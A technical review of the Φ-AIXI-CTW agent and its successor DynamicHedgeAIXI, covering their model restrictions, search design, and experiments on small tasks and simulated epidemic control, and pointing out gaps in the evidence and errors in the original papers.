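For MC-AIXI-CTW, Veness and colleagues proved that if trees of the available depth can express the environment, the squared error in the model's estimate of any policy's value, summed over the agent's life, grows only logarithmically. The bound contains the factor $2H^3r_{max}^2$, where $H$ is the planning horizon and $r_{max}$ the largest reward, because errors accumulate over a simulated future. The proof relies on accurate predictions of whole percepts, including the observations. Yang-Zhao and colleagues prove no such result for Φ-AIXI-CTW. The same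 argument should work if the abstract states form a Markov decision process that the trees can express, but feature selection does not ensure this.

### Two restrictions on the model

Φ-BCTW assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, so anything else in the history can affect the prediction only through a predicate. In *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, Yang-Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such a state generally leaves out some information relevant to prediction, which biases the model.

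In one experiment on the epidemic task, for example, 17 of the 34 selected predicates were binary digits of the number of times the agent had taken some action in the last $N$ cycles. The next value of such a digit depends on the new action and on the old one that is about to drop out of the window. The agent has a complete record of its actions, so it can always compute the real value. But a simulation continues from the current state alone, which generally doesn't show which action is about to drop out, so the trees can only estimate the digit's next value.

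The second restriction is that every tree tests the predicates in a fixed order. When Veness and colleagues sketched trees with predicates, they allowed any predicate at any node. In Φ-BCTW, all nodes at the same depth test the same predicate, so a useful predicate that comes after a useless one causes the same duplication as a distant bit in a suffix tree.

This costs prior weight. If a tree may have up to three levels, a useful test at the top has a code of 3 bits, but the same test behind one useless predicate takes 7, so its prior weight is 16 times smaller. Behind five useless predicates, in a deeper tree, it takes 127 bits. (Branches that no data have reached are effectively free, because the weights of all the possible subtrees there add up to 1.)

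It also requires more data, because the experience is split among the copies of the test. The earlier example shows this if we add a second predicate $q$ that is unrelated to the bit being predicted but happened to be true for two of the three ones and one of the three zeros. When both predicates are true, the probability that the next bit is 1 falls from 6/7 to 5/6 if the tree tests $p$ first, and to 5/7 if it tests $q$ first. More data would remove the difference, but with 34 predicates there can be many copies of each test.

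According to the printed formula, a reward tree reads its context backwards, newest bits first, so the first reward tree tests all 34 bits of the new state before it reaches the action. In the epidemic task, quarantining the whole network carries a penalty of 1,133 and doing nothing carries none, whatever the infection rate. To predict this penalty from the action bits, a tree must first split on every state predicate, although some of the selected predicates describe recent actions and can partly compensate. Yang-Zhao and colleagues give no rule for ordering the predicates, though they could have used the retention rates from RF-BDD.

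### A search tree for life

In MC-AIXI-CTW, each node of the search tree stands for a history. A history never repeats, so after each decision the program either clears the tree or keeps only the part that follows from what happened. It therefore redoes most of the search in every cycle. Nguyen and colleagues criticised the agent for needing many simulations at every step. In the Tiger problem, Veness and colleagues reported that the agent needed 25,000 simulations per decision, which took 10.6 seconds, to get close to optimal play.

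Because states can repeat, Φ-AIXI-CTW keeps its search nodes and their value estimates for as long as it runs. When the agent returns to a state, it can build on all the earlier simulations that passed through that state. Yang-Zhao and colleagues write that this greatly reduces the number of simulations needed per step, because feature selection leaves what they call a "small" state space.

With 23 to 34 binary features, there are between 8.4 million and 17 billion possible states. At the upper end, 11 actions per state would require estimating about 189 billion values, far too many for the 32 gigabytes of memory in Yang-Zhao and colleagues' computer. The approach depends on the agent visiting few of these states and returning to them often. It helps that many combinations of features are impossible, but if just 20 of the features behaved like independent coin flips, any particular state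 would recur only about once in a million cycles. Yang-Zhao and colleagues don't report how many states their agent visited.

The stored values can also become outdated, because the model that produced them keeps changing. A node's value is a plain average that weights old and new simulations equally. Suppose 1,000 early simulations of an action gave an average of 0, and the improved model now gives 10. After 1,000 new simulations the stored average is only 5, and it takes 9,000 new simulations in total to reach 9. The search also prefers actions with high averages, so an action with an outdated low value gets few of the simulations that would correct it. If the model eventually settles and the search keeps returning to the state, the old results become a negligible share of the average. The agent could correct its values sooner by giving recent simulations more weight or occasionally clearing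 the tree, but Yang-Zhao and colleagues mention neither.

A state reached early in a simulation has more cycles left to collect rewards before the horizon than the same state reached near the end. If both occurrences share a node, its average mixes reward totals over different lengths of time. Giving the state a separate node for each number of remaining cycles would solve this but make the tree larger.

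Sharing nodes also makes it harder for the search to identify actions worth taking for the information they bring. The agent can reach the same state before and after learning something important, but a node for the state alone has one value for both cases. Φ-AIXI-CTW therefore relies heavily on random actions for exploration. In the epidemic experiments, the share of random actions started high, fell to 3% and stayed there.

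## Tests on small tasks and epidemic control, and the 2024 successor

Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested Φ-AIXI-CTW on four small tasks that require different kinds of memory, and then on controlling a simulated epidemic.

### Four small tasks

In biased rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays at random, except that it repeats rock after winning with rock. The agent has to remember only the last round, but playing well also takes some planning. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, an agent that answers the repeated rock with paper and otherwise plays at random earns 0.1 per round on average. If it plays scissors in all other rounds instead, it earns 0.25, because it loses to rock more often and so gets more chances to beat the repeated rock.

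In Taxi, the agent fetches a passenger from one corner of a 2×5 grid and earns 100 for delivering them to the right destination. The latest observation contains everything the agent needs, but a trip can take 12 actions. The original task has a 5×5 grid with walls. Yang-Zhao and colleagues shrank it to shorten the planning horizon and make the results less sensitive to the algorithms' settings.

In Jackpot, the agent bets or passes at each step. If the step number is a multiple of any number on a fixed list, a bet wins 1 with 70% probability. At all other steps, a bet loses 1 with 70% probability. The observation never changes, so the agent has to count steps.

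In Stop Heist, the agent guards a bank and sees whether a known suspect has arrived. Each arrival makes further arrivals more likely, and frequent arrivals make a heist more likely, so the agent needs a record of the recent past. Stopping the suspect gives a reward of 100 during a heist and −1 at any other time. Missing a heist gives a reward of −100.

The two baselines, U-Tree and PARSS-DT, grow a decision tree of states. U-Tree splits a state on a predicate when a statistical test finds a significant difference between the estimated action values on the two sides. PARSS-DT splits when those values are far enough apart. Both could choose from the same predicates as Φ-AIXI-CTW. Every task except Taxi had 1,000 predicates, including useless ones such as random bits.

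| Task | What the agent must track | U-Tree | PARSS-DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | The last round | Did well | Improved slowly |
| Taxi | The latest observation | Did poorly | Did poorly |
| Jackpot | The number of steps | Did poorly | Did poorly |
| Stop Heist | Recent arrivals | Did well | Did well |

Φ-AIXI-CTW matched or beat both baselines on every task. Yang-Zhao and colleagues suggest that Taxi and Jackpot require more predicates than the other two tasks, and that the baselines tend to make spurious splits. The second explanation is plausible because, at a significance level of 5%, about 50 out of 1,000 useless predicates would pass a test by chance, and the baselines looked for new splits every 100 steps. Φ-AIXI-CTW first used RF-BDD to shorten the list of predicates. Its advantage may therefore come from this filter rather than from the way it learns. Running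 the baselines on the filtered list would have shown which was responsible.

Stop Heist is also a weak test of memory. Stopping the suspect is the better choice whenever the chance of a heist is above 1 in 201. An agent that always stops the suspect needs no memory, and it earns at most 1 less reward per step than an agent that foresees every heist.

### The epidemic task

The epidemic spreads through a network of 1,133 people with 5,451 links between them, which comes from a dataset of email contacts. Each person is susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious or recovered, and recovered people eventually become susceptible again. At each step, a susceptible person with $k$ infectious contacts becomes exposed with probability

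$$\frac{1-(1-\beta)^k}{\omega}$$

where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $\omega$ is the person's immunity level, which starts at 1. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, in which Yang-Zhao and colleagues reused the task, gives $\beta$ as 0.2. Three infectious contacts then lead to infection 49% of the time, or 24% if vaccination has raised $\omega$ to 2.

The agent sees only the test results. With the parameters in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection*, an infectious person tests positive at 72% of steps and a susceptible person at 1%. Each person's results are noisy, but the total number of positives is a good guide to the size of the epidemic.

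There are 11 actions. The agent can do nothing, vaccinate one of five groups, or quarantine the top 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the network. Both the groups and the quarantines follow a ranking by betweenness centrality. A quarantine removes all of a person's links for one step and costs 1 per person. A vaccination costs 0.5 per person and lasts until the end of the episode. A second one raises immunity again, and any more have no effect. The reward at each step is

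$$r=-\lambda\cdot\text{Positives}-\text{Cost of the action}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of infections relative to the cost of control. Ending the epidemic brings a bonus of 2 per person, or 2,266, which would pay for two steps of full quarantine. An episode stops after 1,000 steps if the epidemic is still going.

Yang-Zhao and colleagues ran the agent with two values of $\lambda$ and two strengths of vaccine.

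| λ | Immunity after one and two vaccinations | Predicates kept | Behaviour learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 and 4 | 34 | Quarantines almost always and ends the epidemic quickly |
| 10 | 10 and 20 | 23 | Mostly vaccinates, with occasional quarantines; ends the epidemic more slowly, but with a higher average reward |
| 1 | 2 and 4 | 29 | Quarantines and vaccinates about equally often, in no clear pattern, but does better than random |
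| 1 | 10 and 20 | 34 | Mostly does nothing |

A rough calculation with the parameters from *Dynamic Knowledge Injection* shows why $\lambda$ makes such a difference. If everyone had the average number of contacts and nobody intervened, the epidemic would settle with about 45% of the network infectious and around 390 positive tests per step. The penalty for doing nothing would be about 390 per step when $\lambda$ is 1 and 3,900 when it is 10. Quarantining everyone carries a penalty of 1,133 per step, plus the penalty for the remaining positive tests, and eventually ends any epidemic because nobody can infect anyone else. Of these two policies, doing nothing has the lower penalty per step at $\lambda=1$ and full quarantine does at $\lambda=10$.

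The agent's behaviour changed in the same direction, which is a good sign. But both of these policies ignore every observation, and a fair test would compare the agent with them. That comparison matters most for the run with $\lambda=10$ and weak vaccines, the only one in which Yang-Zhao and colleagues think the agent may have learned optimal behaviour. In the sample episode from that run, the agent chose some form of quarantine at every step but one, so a fixed rule might have done about as well.

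With strong vaccines and $\lambda=10$, the agent never learned to stop vaccinating. Vaccinating the whole network twice takes ten actions and costs 1,133 in total. Every vaccination after that adds about 113 to the cost without any benefit. Yang-Zhao and colleagues explain that the full list of predicates did not give the agent enough information to tell when another dose would be useless. The agent had learned that vaccination was valuable in states with certain infection rates, so it vaccinated whenever it returned to them.

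They expect that better predicates would solve this. A predicate that counts a group's vaccinations during the episode would be easy to write, but RF-BDD might well discard it because the present infection rate already predicts most of the present reward. Immunity, like the light in the hall with two doors, matters mainly for later rewards.

### Which predicates survived

The four RF-BDD runs kept 120 predicates in total, counting repeats. The last column below shows how many of each type would be expected from random picks from the full list.

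| Type of predicate | In the full list | Kept over four runs | Expected from random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed infection rate | 55 | 27 | 4 |
| Change in infection rate | 80 | 29 | 6 |
| Share of recent steps with a given action | 693 | 51 | 56 |
| Exact sequence of recent actions | 633 | 13 | 51 |
| Trend in the reward | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Infection rate from a particle filter | 20 | 0 | 2 |

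The filter strongly favoured infection data, which is unsurprising because the reward counts the positive tests in the same observation that gives the current infection rate. Yang-Zhao and colleagues cite the action sequences as evidence that RF-BDD "is not perfect", since the ones it kept had no apparent use. The action shares may be a bigger problem, because they make up over two-fifths of the features and the filter kept them at about the rate of a random draw. Some may help to predict the effects of recent quarantines, but there is no sign in the numbers that the filter chose them for that.

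A particle filter estimates the hidden state of the epidemic by simulating many possible versions of it and favouring those that fit the test results. These predicates should have been useful because they draw on the disease model in the agent's background theory. Yang-Zhao and colleagues attribute the failure to using too few particles, which can collapse to a few poor guesses. Each filter had only 100 particles to represent the states of 1,133 people.

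Yang-Zhao and colleagues also replaced RF-BDD with an ordinary random forest, which builds many decision trees and ranks features by how much they improve the trees' predictions. With the top 30 features, the agent's average reward fell during training at both vaccine strengths, and its behaviour showed no clear pattern. Those 30 included all eight reward-trend predicates but none of the predicates for the change in infection rate. The researchers think this probably explains the difference, but they report no run that added the missing type to the forest's selection. The reward-trend predicates compare moving averages of the reward. If those averages included the reward being predicted, the predicates would have seemed more useful for choosing the next action than they were.

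### Gaps in the evidence

U-Tree and PARSS-DT showed no improvement on the epidemic task. Yang-Zhao and colleagues report results for these two methods only at $\lambda=1$ and for the random forest only at $\lambda=10$, so they never compare all the methods at the same $\lambda$.

They report no runs of MC-AIXI-CTW, the agent they set out to extend. The epidemic task is far too large for it, but it could handle the small tasks, and Veness and colleagues had already tested it on biased rock-paper-scissors. A comparison on Jackpot would have shown directly what predicates add to a window of recent bits. That comparison would be easy to run today. Noah (2026), in *Even better Open-source AIT Software*, announced an update to a free library whose version of MC-AIXI-CTW is faster and uses less memory than two earlier implementations.

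The experiments also lack a comparison with deep reinforcement learning. A neural network could take the 1,133 test results as input and learn its own features, which would show whether writing predicates is worth the effort. Such a comparison would have to account for the contact network, which Φ-AIXI-CTW is given in advance as part of its background theory. U-Tree and PARSS-DT also benefited from this information, through the predicates.

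In the checklist at the end of the proceedings version of the paper, Yang-Zhao and colleagues answered "No" to providing code and error bars. They omitted error bars, they said, because some results analyse the agent's behaviour in a single run or episode. That justifies omitting them for the sample episodes but not for the learning curves, which could have been averaged over several runs. They don't give the number of runs behind each curve. The complete failure of the baselines is probably not due to chance, but small differences between the curves mean little.

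### DynamicHedgeAIXI

*Dynamic Knowledge Injection* (AAAI 2024) introduced a successor, DynamicHedgeAIXI, that can gain new features while it runs. It keeps several Φ-BCTW models at once, each with its own predicates. A human expert can supply new predicates at any time, and the agent adds a model that uses them.

After every step, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to the reward received, which is Bayes' rule applied to rewards alone. The models have different states, so rewards are the only thing they all predict.

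A new model has no past predictions from which to set its starting weight, so Yang-Zhao and colleagues treat it as if it had made the same predictions as the whole agent up to that point. If the agent starts with ten equally weighted models and drops one of negligible weight each time it adds another, the first model added gets about 1/11 of the total weight and the twentieth about 1/30.

The alternative is to give the new model the weight of the model it replaces, which can be very small. If the old model gave each reward 1% less probability than the agent did, its relative weight would have shrunk by a factor of about $3\times10^{17}$ after 4,000 steps. A new model that predicted 1% better than the agent would need about 4,000 steps to recover that weight.

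To choose an action, the agent runs a separate tree search with each model and takes the action with the highest weighted average value. Each search assumes that its model is right and will guide all later actions, so an action gets no credit for revealing which model is right. AIXI does give credit for this because it plans against the whole mixture.

The main theoretical result limits how much the agent's estimates of future reward can differ from those of the best sequence of models, where the sequence may switch only to a model that has just arrived. The sum of the squared differences over the agent's life stays below a limit proportional to the number of switches and to the logarithm of the number of models the agent has ever had. With a horizon of 10 steps, one switch and 30 models, the limit equals about 136 steps of the largest possible error. The result assumes that the agent's experience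 comes from that sequence of models, so it does not cover a world that none of them describes.

Even under this assumption, the theorem as printed fails in a simple case. Suppose the reward is 1 when a light is on and 0 when it is off, and the agent can't affect the light. One model correctly predicts that the light will be on 90% of the time, and the other predicts 10%. The agent scores each model's reward prediction using the new state, which includes the light. Both models therefore predict every reward perfectly, and their weights stay equal forever. The agent keeps expecting a reward of 0.5 per step instead of 0.9, so the total squared error grows without limit. In practice, a Φ-BCTW model learns from data how its states change, so it would correct this mistake, but its weight doesn't depend on how well it predicts those changes.

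### Tests with a simulated expert

Yang-Zhao and colleagues tested DynamicHedgeAIXI on biased rock-paper-scissors, Taxi and the epidemic with $\lambda=1$, using five random seeds. The agent had up to ten models at a time and replaced the one with the lowest weight every 4,000 steps. Each new model first trained on the preceding 4,000 steps.

Yang-Zhao and colleagues simulated the human expert. They sorted the predicates into informative and uninformative ones and raised the informative share in each new model, starting at 5% and adding five percentage points every 4,000 steps. The advice therefore kept improving, so the tests don't show how the agent would perform with advice that stayed poor or got worse.

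On Taxi and the epidemic, DynamicHedgeAIXI did far better than U-Tree and PARSS-DT. It also improved sooner than HedgeAIXI, a version in which new models inherit the old weights, and the gap was especially large on Taxi. This is good evidence for the rule on starting weights. Yang-Zhao and colleagues did not use Φ-AIXI-CTW as a baseline, so the tests don't show how much DynamicHedgeAIXI improves on it.

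On rock-paper-scissors, DynamicHedgeAIXI eventually played optimally but was less stable than U-Tree. Yang-Zhao and colleagues attribute the instability to frequent shifts of weight to new models. The test schedule may also have contributed. Models for this game have only two predicates, and the number of informative ones is rounded down, so no model would get one informative predicate before step 36,000, or two before step 76,000, under the stated schedule.

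In the epidemic task, the share of random actions starts at 99.99% and is multiplied by 0.999999 at each step. Yang-Zhao and colleagues plot the models' weights up to step 60,000, when about 94% of actions would still be random. The share would take about 3.5 million steps to fall to 3%. Unless the runs were very long, the printed decay factor is probably a mistake.

Yang-Zhao and colleagues say that a key limitation of the approach is "the transfer of a huge burden of learning to the human expert". They suggest running the 2022 feature selection method on small batches of data to propose predicates automatically. This would reduce the expert's work but also bring back RF-BDD's bias toward features that predict immediate rewards.

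In *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2024), members of the same group, adapt DynamicHedgeAIXI to a system with many learning agents, which pay for the harm they cause one another. They call DynamicHedgeAIXI the current best direct approximation of AIXI. They also mention Self-AIXI, an alternative design that replaces expectimax with predictions of the agent's own actions, using a Bayesian mixture over policies.
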